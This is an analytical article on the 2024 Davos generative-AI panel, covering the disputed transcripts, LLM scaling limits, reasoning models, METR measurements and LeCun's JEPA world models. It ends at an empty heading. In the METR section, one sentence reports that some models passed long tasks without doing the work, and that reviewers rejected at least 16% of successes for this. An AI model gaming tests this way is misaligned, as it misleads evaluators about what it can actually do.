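# The Davos 2024 panel on generative AI: LeCun, Ng, Koller, Gomez and Kai-Fu Lee on language models, AGI and open release

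## The session, its speakers and the record of what was said

"The Expanding Universe of Generative Models" was a panel discussion at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on 16 January 2024. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the American magazine The Atlantic, moderated. The panellists were the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Kai-Fu Lee, Andrew Ng, Daphne Koller and Aidan Gomez. LeCun represented Meta's research, and the other four ran companies. They disagreed mainly about whether the technology behind ChatGPT was close to its limit, what human-level AI would need and whether anyone should aim for it, and whether developers should give their models away.

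The session ran from 15:00 to 15:45, according to Digital Watch's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), a set of software-generated summaries and statistics based on the recording. Analytics India Magazine's *5 Must-Watch AI Conversations from World Economic Forum 2024* (2024) counted more than 30 sessions on AI at the forum between 15 and 19 January, and Ng (2024), in *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, wrote that the whole event felt to him like an AI conference. Thompson told the audience that this panel had sold out in 30 seconds.

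### Terms the panel took for granted

Most of the talk was about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, often a word or part of a word. In a World Economic Forum (2024) podcast from the same meeting, Gomez described collecting billions of web pages and then teaching the model to predict the next word. The model learns to translate and write code from this training because the web is full of translations and code. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides from that March, LeCun (2024) wrote that LLMs typically have between 1 billion and 500 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

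LLMs of this kind are autoregressive. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next token from all of it. The probability that it gives to a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

LeCun bases much of his case against LLMs on the fact that a bad token early on becomes part of the input for every later one.

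Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters. The "scaling laws" in Thompson's first question are measured patterns in which a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as those quantities grow together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, though some of the panel doubted that anyone had defined it well.

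On this panel, "open source" mostly meant open weights. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Open source in the strict sense requires more, including enough information about the training data and code for others to rebuild the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on what they disclosed, and gave Meta's Llama 2 100% for access to the model but 40% for openness about its data.

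In January 2024 the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released ten months earlier. Google had announced a competitor, Gemini Ultra, in December but had not yet released it. Both models were closed. Llama 2, the best-known open model, was weaker than either, but developers could download it for free and use it commercially.

### Who was speaking, and for whom

Thompson introduced LeCun as the "inventor of the architecture of neural networks", which overstates his contribution. At Bell Labs, from 1988, LeCun developed the convolutional network, a design that made neural networks good at recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. The World Economic Forum's speaker list identified him only as a professor at New York University, but he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, the title he gave on the Forum's podcast.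 He had handed over leadership of Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2018. Meta's AI strategy was based on releasing models openly, so he was defending his employer's policy when he argued for open release.

LeCun also has a less obvious scientific stake. He told the panel that he had worked on video prediction for nine years, and in his slides he recommends that researchers abandon generative models for a design of his own. He predicted at Davos that nobody "in their right mind" would use autoregressive LLMs once that design worked.

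Kai-Fu Lee made his name with a 1988 doctoral thesis on recognizing continuous speech from any speaker. He later founded Microsoft's research laboratory in China, ran Google China and became a venture capitalist. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI in Beijing, and within eight months investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Its open model Yi-34B had reached the top of a ranking on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Lee needed open release to be legal and respectable, but 01.AI also planned closed models for paying customers. On stage he said he was "not maximally" for openness.

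Thompson was also referring to Yi when he joked, at Lee's and LeCun's expense, about the horror of a Chinese model based partly on American infrastructure "built by a French guy". Five weeks later, the New York Times reported that some of 01.AI's technology came from Llama. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread a discussion on Hugging Face and that what 01.AI did was "unremarkable".

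Ng was an early advocate of training neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), now the standard hardware. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the online course company Coursera. By 2024 he ran DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, and AI Fund, which builds start-ups. Both businesses benefit from cheap models that anyone can build on. In his letter about Davos, he urges readers to protect open-source software from regulation and recommends a new DeepLearning.AI course.

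Koller co-founded Coursera with Ng and is known for her research on Bayesian and other probabilistic models, which represent uncertainty explicitly. Her company, Insitro, applies machine learning to biology and drug discovery. Early in the session, she said that data had been the biggest cause of recent progress and that much of the most useful data was still in silos in fields like biology and health care. Insitro had an interest in that claim, though it had no general chatbot to sell.

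Gomez was 20 when he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every LLM. He was co-founder and chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cohere kept its main model, Command, closed, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored it 67% for access, the same as GPT-4. Gomez told the panel that companies trying to build a competitive advantage should have the right to keep their models closed.

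Nobody on the stage worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That matters most for the argument about open release, where the speakers complained about lobbyists and a few West Coast companies with nobody there to answer for them. The closest thing to a reply came from Thompson, who relayed a remark Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made at a dinner the night before.

By Digital Watch's count, LeCun spoke for 711 seconds, a third of the panellists' total speaking time. Lee spoke for 417 seconds, Koller for 374, Gomez for 353 and Ng for 273.

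### The running order

Thompson began by asking whether AI would keep improving at the pace of the previous two years or level off. Lee expected a slight slowdown, Ng and Gomez expected progress to feel faster or to be faster, and Koller turned the discussion to data. LeCun then compared the text an LLM reads with what a small child sees, and the panel talked at length about video, cause and effect, and whether tools and engineering could make up for what LLMs lacked. Thompson next asked whether researchers should aim to build machines that are better than humans in general, and the discussion then moved to open source. With about a minute and a half left, he asked each speaker for one thing that would make AI a force for equality. LeCun said that economic equality was a question of fiscal policy, Ng wanted training for workers, Koller wanted schools to teach structured thinking, Lee wanted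 global competition, and Gomez wanted everyone to have access in their own language and culture.

Some of these answers were closely related to the speaker's business. Koller acknowledged this, saying that education was perhaps an unsurprising answer from a co-founder of Coursera.

### What did LeCun say about language models?

Two full transcripts of the session exist. The World Economic Forum published one generated by speech recognition software, with a warning to check it against the audio. Thompson posted the other, *WEF Panel*, on LinkedIn. Both contain mistakes, and they contradict each other on a key sentence, LeCun's verdict on whether LLMs were running out of room to improve. Digital Watch's machine-generated summary and Communications Today's *Davos 2024* (2024), a reprint of a report by the Indian business site Moneycontrol, also bear on that sentence.

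| Record | Kind of record | LeCun on LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Economic Forum | Machine transcript | "it's saturating" |
| Thompson | Moderator's published transcript | "it's accelerating" |
| Digital Watch | Machine summary of the recording | "reaching saturation" |
| Communications Today | Press report | "no question of saturating" |

"Saturating" is almost certainly right. In both transcripts LeCun's next words are "Indeed, we're running out of data", and he adds that developers were already using basically all the public text on the internet. That is a reason to think LLMs are near a limit, and it makes no sense as support for "accelerating". A few sentences later he says the field is missing "some essential science and new architectures", and in his slides from March he says autoregressive LLMs "are doomed".

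LeCun opened his answer with "I totally agree with Daphne", which is some evidence against this, since Koller had just been optimistic about data. But her optimism was about new kinds of data, such as data from self-driving cars, while LeCun limited his remark to "the paradigm of LLM". In Thompson's version, Koller also answers "True", and then "Perhaps", when he suggests that there is not much more text on the web. The Forum's text omits both replies.

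The Moneycontrol wording is probably a garbled version of "There's no question it is saturating", the wording in the Forum's transcript. Replacing "it is" with "of" reverses the meaning. The same article later reports LeCun as saying that the world is running out of data, which fits the transcript's version. Its quotations are loose elsewhere too, so it is weak evidence for his exact words. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, summarised the panel as agreeing that "internet data seems saturated". This is also consistent with the transcript, though LeCun was describing the models rather than the data.

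Both transcripts reverse the meaning of another of LeCun's sentences. After he describes how much a four-year-old has learned about how the world works, the transcripts read "we can do this with LLMs today". He must have said "can't", since he immediately goes on to discuss the missing science. He made the same argument on the World Economic Forum podcast, where he said "we don't know how to do this in machines".

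### Other gaps in the record

Both transcripts contain errors. In the Forum's transcript, Ng starts a remark about AGI but then talks about running models on people's own devices. Thompson's version begins the remark with "Edge AI", the usual name for running models that way. Thompson's version also has "stretch pad" where Ng said scratchpad, and says OpenAI "climbed up" where LeCun complained that it had clammed up.

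The Forum's omissions are more serious, because in several of the missing lines speakers contradicted each other or declared an interest. LeCun described practical uses of AI as an "off ramp" from the road of scientific progress, and Koller objected to the phrase. The Forum's text changes "off ramp" to "offering it" and omits her objection. Digital Watch's summary, which comes from the recording, includes the objection, so Thompson did not add it in editing. The Forum's text also omits LeCun's remark that building a machine smarter than humans at everything was "still the goal" of FAIR, and Lee's remark that 01.AI had followed Meta's example on open release.

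Neither transcript contains any discussion of human extinction, although the official session page, the World Economic Forum's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), had advertised a look at "risks and opportunities". Thompson brought up "bad guys" misusing open models, and asked how anyone would know if machines that trained one another were corrupting themselves. Ng granted that people could put intelligence to "nefarious purposes", but the conversation went no further in that direction. At the same meeting, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in his address of an "existential threat" from the runaway development of AI, according to a World Economic Forum (2024) round-up.

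## Whether language models were near their limit

Lee, who answered first, expected AI progress to slow a little but continue at "incredible rates". He pointed to MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. He said models had scored in the 40s and 50s two years earlier and now scored 90. He expected diminishing returns from more computing power and data, but said AI was "definitely not at the plateau". His company, 01.AI, had started late, he said, and had made large gains by improving its data and training methods rather than by scaling.

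MMLU was a poor guide to future progress, though. Each question has four options, so scores range from about 25% for guessing to 100%. A model at 90% has little room left, so scores were bound to flatten whether or not the models kept improving.

Ng agreed that scaling was getting harder, but thought progress would feel as if it were speeding up, because it would come from several directions at once. He expected models to get much better at understanding images, and more models to run on people's own devices. He also expected progress on agents, which he said were "not totally working right now". Agents take an instruction and "do work for you for half an hour", browsing web pages and doing research.

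Gomez went further and predicted that progress would accelerate, since the next generation of GPUs would make larger models and more compute-intensive methods practical. When Thompson asked what he would do with twice the computing power, Gomez said he would double the size of his model.

According to the Forum's transcript, LeCun said that autoregressive LLMs were "saturating", though that word is disputed, because developers were running out of text. He said that further progress would take scientific breakthroughs, which might come in one year or in ten.

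### The four-year-old and the web

LeCun supported this with a calculation that he has repeated many times since. He compared the text that trains a large model with what a child sees in the first four years of life:

Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 20 million bytes per second × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is about 58 times larger. LeCun said 50, which comes from rounding the child's figure down to 10¹⁵. He also said a person would need 150,000 to 200,000 years to read the text. Le (2025) reproduces LeCun's written version in *Model Distillation*. It assumes a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, which comes to about 171,000 years.

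The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 20 million bytes per second is questionable. LeCun gets it by assuming that each of two million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes per second. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Knoche (2026) cites recordings from guinea-pig retinas that suggest about 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth as much. Because both eyes see mostly the same things, Knoche also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the first, which brings the total to about 1.5 million bytes per second. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience paper, gives a lower figure of one million bits (125,000 bytes) per second leaving the retina.

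By Knoche's count, developers of leading open models now train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, compared with LeCun's figure of 10 trillion. The table repeats LeCun's calculation at each rate, using both 10 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

| Rate through the optic nerves | Bytes seen by age four | Compared with 10 trillion tokens | Compared with 40 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 MB/s (LeCun at Davos) | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times | 14 times |
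| 2 MB/s (a tenth of that) | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 MB/s (guinea-pig recordings) | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 4.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.125 MB/s (lowest estimate) | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |

The answer also depends on where in the visual system you measure the data. In an interview that HackerNoon transcribed, LeCun described his figure as information that had reached the child's visual cortex, but *The restless brain* puts the flow into the relevant layer of the visual cortex at only 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, the child would have taken in about 1/280 as much data as the 10 trillion tokens contain.

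LeCun has since changed his numbers. He was still saying 50 times in London in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that, at a summit in Paris in 2026, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and said that a four-year-old had seen about the same amount, which does not support the article's headline. That works out at 1.7 million bytes per second, less than a tenth of the Davos rate.

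A common objection is that most of what a child sees is redundant. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour takes in billions of bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun answers, in the version that Le copied, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. The model learns by predicting a hidden part of its input from the rest, which it can only do if the parts are related. He's right, but this redundancy means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. Text is redundant too. Knoche estimates that a token, which takes 16 bits to store, contains about 4 bits of real information. On that basis, Knoche calculates that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through vision as a 2026 text corpus contains.

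The development of blind children is a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter on Knoche's post pointed out that people born blind grow up just as intelligent as everyone else, even though more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is probably visual. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", and the paper notes that most blind children are late in building a vocabulary. A systematic review, *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment*, also describes visually impaired children learning language in the same pattern as sighted children, but more slowly.

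Blind adults, however, judge the similarity of visual words almost exactly as sighted adults do. They also associate blue with cold and red with hot, and Campbell and colleagues cite work that predicts such associations from the contexts in which people use colour words. So vision helps, but a child can do without nearly all the bytes in LeCun's calculation, and language contains a surprising amount of information about things the learner has never seen. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind children still touch things, hear them and act on them.

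The comparison looks very different if you count words. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. An LLM trained on 10 trillion tokens is given more than 100,000 times as much. Children learn language from far less of it than LLMs do, which seems a better argument than the one LeCun gave for his view that something is missing.

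### What running out of text would mean

Even if the child had seen 50 times as much data, it wouldn't follow that LLMs had stopped improving. LeCun also needed to assume that they improve mainly by reading more text. The scaling laws show where that assumption holds. The version from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Knoche uses, is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain for any model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Both exponents are roughly 0.3, so doubling the data cuts the last term by only about a fifth, which is the diminishing return that Lee described.

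If D stops growing, making the model bigger cannot bring the error below E + B/D^β. In this sense, LeCun was right that a model trained only to predict a fixed collection of text has a limit.

In practice D kept growing, and developers can get more out of the text they have. Knoche reports that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. He also describes a 2025 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents based on related pairs of existing ones. Adding these documents to the training data gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given.

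The loss L measures how well a model predicts text, which isn't the same as how well it solves problems. Ng, Lee and Gomez all suggested ways to make models better at solving problems without making them much better at predicting text.

### Scratchpads, tools and self-play

Ng pointed out that people complain about LLMs being bad at multiplication, but are bad at it themselves without pencil and paper. Take 347 × 86. A model that has to answer at once must write the first digit before it has worked anything out. The answer is close to 30,000, so that digit could be a 2 or a 3 depending on an exact calculation, and the network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. With a scratchpad, it can write:

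347 × 80 = 27,760

347 × 6 = 2,082

27,760 + 2,082 = 29,842

When a language model works through a problem line by line, each line is easier than the whole problem and becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun objected that an autoregressive model's mistakes stay in its input, but correct intermediate results stay there too, and so do any corrections the model makes.

Lee preferred what he called "gluing", which meant attaching other software to the model. If a model makes things up, developers can attach a search engine, so that the model answers from documents it has retrieved. If it is bad at mathematics, they can attach a calculator such as Wolfram Alpha. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Lee admitted this was inelegant, but thought it could cover up many of the problems while researchers worked on something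 better.

Gomez conceded more to LeCun. He said developers wouldn't "make it" if they just kept doing what they were doing with autoregressive models. He worried that they were running out of people who could teach the models. At first anyone off the street could improve a model by writing good answers for it. Then it took a master's student in mathematics, then someone with a PhD, "and then who?" Because human knowledge limited how far this strategy could go, he proposed self-play, in which models improve by working with one another, as game-playing programs had improved by playing against themselves.

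Self-play works in chess or Go because the rules decide who won. Most other fields have no such rules, which was the difficulty behind Thompson's question about machines corrupting themselves. Gomez said the machines would need access to the real world to test their ideas, and Koller held the same view. Ideas in mathematics and programming turned out to be easier to test.

### How reasoning models learn

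In September 2024, eight months after the panel, OpenAI released o1, an LLM trained to reason at length before it answers. Other developers soon followed with reasoning models of their own. The main method is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check:

1. Developers start with an LLM that has already learned from text, and collect problems with checkable answers, such as equations with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
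2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning every time.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
5. The model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats over a large number of problems.

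Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so in a common version of the method each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The model finds good solutions without being shown any, and training makes it use those approaches more often. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but solvable in at least some attempts.

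This approach combines the panel's three suggestions. The model learns to use Ng's scratchpad well, and added software, the checker, serves as the teacher that Gomez couldn't find. The approach also partly answers Thompson, since a wrong answer earns no reward however convincing it sounds. The obvious weakness is that a program can't check the answers to most questions.

LeCun hasn't been persuaded. Four months after o1 came out, he was still saying "Scaling is saturating", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he accepts that a system can check its own programs and proofs. But he calls producing many answers and picking the best a "very primitive" form of search, and says that systems that do it are "no longer pure LLMs".

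That makes his Davos forecast hard to test. Reasoning models start out as LLMs trained on text, and they still write one token at a time. If they count as autoregressive LLMs, the paradigm was far from its limit in January 2024. If they don't, he may have been right about "pure" LLMs, but developers got past the limit in months, with much less new science than he thought they needed.

### The pace since 2024

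The best-known measurements of the pace come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length is measured by the time a human expert takes, and the agent may be much faster or slower. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR gives each model about eight tries at each task, and that the tasks are mostly in software. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

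METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole period it studied, but every 131 days since 2023. These rates are equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year.

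These numbers have problems. METR says it has few tasks left that the newest models can't do, which is a milder form of the problem with MMLU. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, because some models had found ways to pass without doing the work. Even if you discount the longest tasks heavily, it's hard to see a slowdown in this data, and Ng's forecast of half-hour agents now looks modest.

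METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure, based on a combined benchmark score, as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It based the assessment on internal data, interviews with about 15 employees, and 11 weeks at the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

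The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the result is roughly what Gomez predicted. His reason was only partly right, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Lee could have been right about diminishing returns from scaling and still wrong that progress would slow down.

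Revenue growth has also sped up. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This supports Lee's other claim, that LLMs still had a great deal of commercial value to deliver.

LeCun was right that LLMs need enormous amounts of data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that the models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks most recent progress came from broader and better training data. But much of that data no longer comes from the web. Developers pay experts to write it, or have models generate it and use programs to check it. The supply of public text was a real limit in January 2024, but LeCun was wrong to treat it as the limit on what language models could do.

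## What human-level AI would need, and whether to aim for it

LeCun did not expect text to be enough for human-level AI, however well developers used it. He thought a machine would have to learn how the physical world works, mostly from video, but he told the panel that nobody knew how to make it do so. Video was plentiful; he estimated that people uploaded 16,000 hours of it, about as long as a four-year-old has been awake, to YouTube every 30 minutes.

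### The falling pen

Researchers had tried to train networks on images and video much as LLMs are trained on text, by removing part of the input and having the network restore it. LeCun said this worked poorly for images and had not worked for video.

Thompson gave the example of a machine that watches him drop a pen and predicts that it will fall. LeCun replied that most people can't predict the pen's exact path but can predict that it will fall. He said babies learn this at about nine months.

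A language model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible video frame. If a network must output a single frame, and training penalises the squared error in each pixel, the expected error is lowest when it outputs the average of the possible frames. If a pen is equally likely to tip left or right, that average shows two half-transparent pens, which is not a possible outcome.

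LeCun's answer was to predict "in abstract representation space". One network compresses each frame into a set of numbers that keeps the pen's rough position and drops unpredictable detail. A second network predicts only those numbers. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Meta's largest published version is the subject of Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, where the training objective is:

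minimise ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches removed. The encoder E turns a clip into a representation. The predictor P takes the representation of x and markers Δ for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the representations of those patches. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between prediction and target.

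This objective has a useless solution, called collapse. If E gives the same output for every clip, P can predict it perfectly, and the error is zero although the network has learned nothing. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse in the same way, because its target is the real video.

The remaining two symbols show how V-JEPA 2 prevents this. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of E's. The "stop gradient", sg, keeps the training algorithm from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict. LeJEPA, a later design by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, prevents the problem more directly by pushing the representations of different inputs towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a fixed spread, which a constant can't match because it has no spread.

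### From prediction to planning

A system that only watches video can't choose what to do. For that, LeCun wanted a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Planning then means searching for the actions a₁, …, a_T that bring the predicted final state as close as possible to the goal. LeCun said only very simple robotic systems worked like this in 2024. They didn't "run very fast", according to Thompson, or "learn very fast", according to the World Economic Forum.

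Assran and colleagues built a version for a robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC, in which the goal is given as a photograph. The system samples 800 possible moves, predicts the result of each, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and samples again around them. After ten rounds the arm makes the best move, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The encoder was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, but the action-conditioned part was trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The team tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. They also tested Octo, which imitates recorded robot actions, and Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to predict the results of actions. The table gives success rates over ten trials in the second laboratory.

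| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each move, while Cosmos took four minutes despite evaluating only a tenth as many options. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting every detail wastes effort, though his own laboratory ran the comparison and adapted Cosmos for it.

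Researchers also helped the robot. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Longer plans were harder because the model feeds each prediction back in as input, so its errors accumulate. LeCun criticizes autoregressive LLMs for the same problem, which his own design shares. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found another obstacle: planning fails when the goal lies further in the future than the model's predictions extend, even if those predictions are perfect.

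### A proof and a brittle robot

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this approach at a start-up, AMI Labs. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it. The best public evidence on the underlying science comes from two preprints LeCun co-wrote in May 2026.

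Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA can recover the real variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position. The proof assumes that each hidden variable z has a Gaussian distribution and changes from one view to the next according to:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

The noise η is new each time, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of z carries over. LeJEPA learns a representation that changes as little as possible between views. If ρ is 0.9, a faithful copy of z has a correlation of 0.9 between views. For a component that is quadratic in z, the correlation falls to 0.9², or 0.81, and for a cubic one it falls to 0.73. Any distortion therefore makes the representation less stable, so the best solution is the true variables, up to a rotation.

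Within the class of worlds the paper considers, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the encoder recovered them with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the movements came from an agent pursuing goals, R² never exceeded 0.5, partly because such an agent visits only a narrow range of positions. This looks like a serious problem for learning from video, since people and animals mostly move for a purpose.

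*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested several world models on pushing a block into position in a simulator. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. In a separate robustness test, its success rate was 50.8% before any changes, but fell to 6% when the researchers changed the background colour and to 12% when they changed the block's shape. Its prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would work.

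Some of this fragility comes from training on too little data. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that models handled new colours much better if they used visual features another network had already learned from a large set of images. A child who has learned to push a square block can usually push a round one, but every model still failed when objects changed shape, because a different shape moves differently when pushed.

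### What video generators learned

LeCun told the panel that prediction in pixel space had "failed so far". A month later, OpenAI announced Sora, which generated realistic videos up to a minute long. Modern generators avoid the half-transparent pens by turning random noise into one possible future instead of an average of many, so the pen tips left in one video and right in another.

A realistic video can still get the physics wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the motion in 1,280 videos from eight generators. In the free-fall task, for example, the distance an object falls must grow with the square of the time, so it should fall four times as far in twice the time. The best of the eight scored 57.76 out of 100 across 40 tasks, and up to 15 of those points were for keeping the scene consistent. The study tested no video model from Google or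 OpenAI, so the score may understate what the best generators could do.

LeCun's case against predicting pixels has more support in robot control. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gave the same small planner different visual encoders and tested it in a simulator. The planner almost always succeeded with V-JEPA encoders and mostly failed with encoders trained to reconstruct pixels. LeCun was wrong that predicting pixels couldn't produce good video, but he may well be right that it's an inefficient way to decide how to move a robot arm.

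His argument also suggests that language models should have trouble with vision, and they do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it is better evidence of where models fail than of how often. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

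LLMs may still be able to learn to see. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell where things are after part of a scene moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions about relative position, and people scored 87.2%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. But people often answered as if nothing had moved, and the models beat them without any special component for three-dimensional space. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models all failed 16% of its visual questions, before GPT-6 Astra was added.

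### Cause and effect

Koller thought video was only part of the answer. She said that babies also learn cause and effect "by intervening in the world and seeing what happens", while LLMs were "just doing associations".

Statisticians write the probability of Y when you observe X as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y when you set X yourself as P(Y | do(X)). In an invented medical example, half of a group of patients have an inflammation. A certain protein is high in 90% of the inflamed patients and 10% of the others. Organ damage occurs in 80% of the inflamed patients and 20% of the others, and the protein has no effect on the damage.

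P(damage | protein low) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

P(damage | do(protein low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Among patients with high protein the figure is 74%. A model that learned only from records would detect the gap between 74% and 26% and might recommend a drug to lower the protein, but the drug wouldn't help. A small randomised trial would correct the mistake, while more records of the same kind wouldn't.

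LeCun's reply that a world model understands causality because it predicts what an action will do is only partly true. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings of a person steering a robot arm, so its training data included interventions, but it never chose any itself to test its predictions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a JEPA can predict accurately without recovering the causes of what it sees, and Klindt and colleagues leave treating actions as interventions to future work.

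Gomez sided with both of them. He had already said that current methods alone would not be enough, and he now said this was because models lacked experience of the real world. Once a company puts a model into a product, he said, its weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from its users. He thought these obstacles could be overcome. Lee called world models "a great thing for researchers to work on", but too far off for a start-up. He would let universities and large companies make the discoveries, and "then we'll follow".

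Koller wanted computers to design experiments, from dropping a pen to putting five chemicals into a cell. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported such a test in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tried them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, they had cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. The work covered a single protein, and people still handled the reagents, but it is close to what Koller asked for, and a language model did it without the new architecture that LeCun considered necessary. It's less clear how much GPT-5 learned about why the better mixtures worked.

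### Aeroplanes, birds and cars

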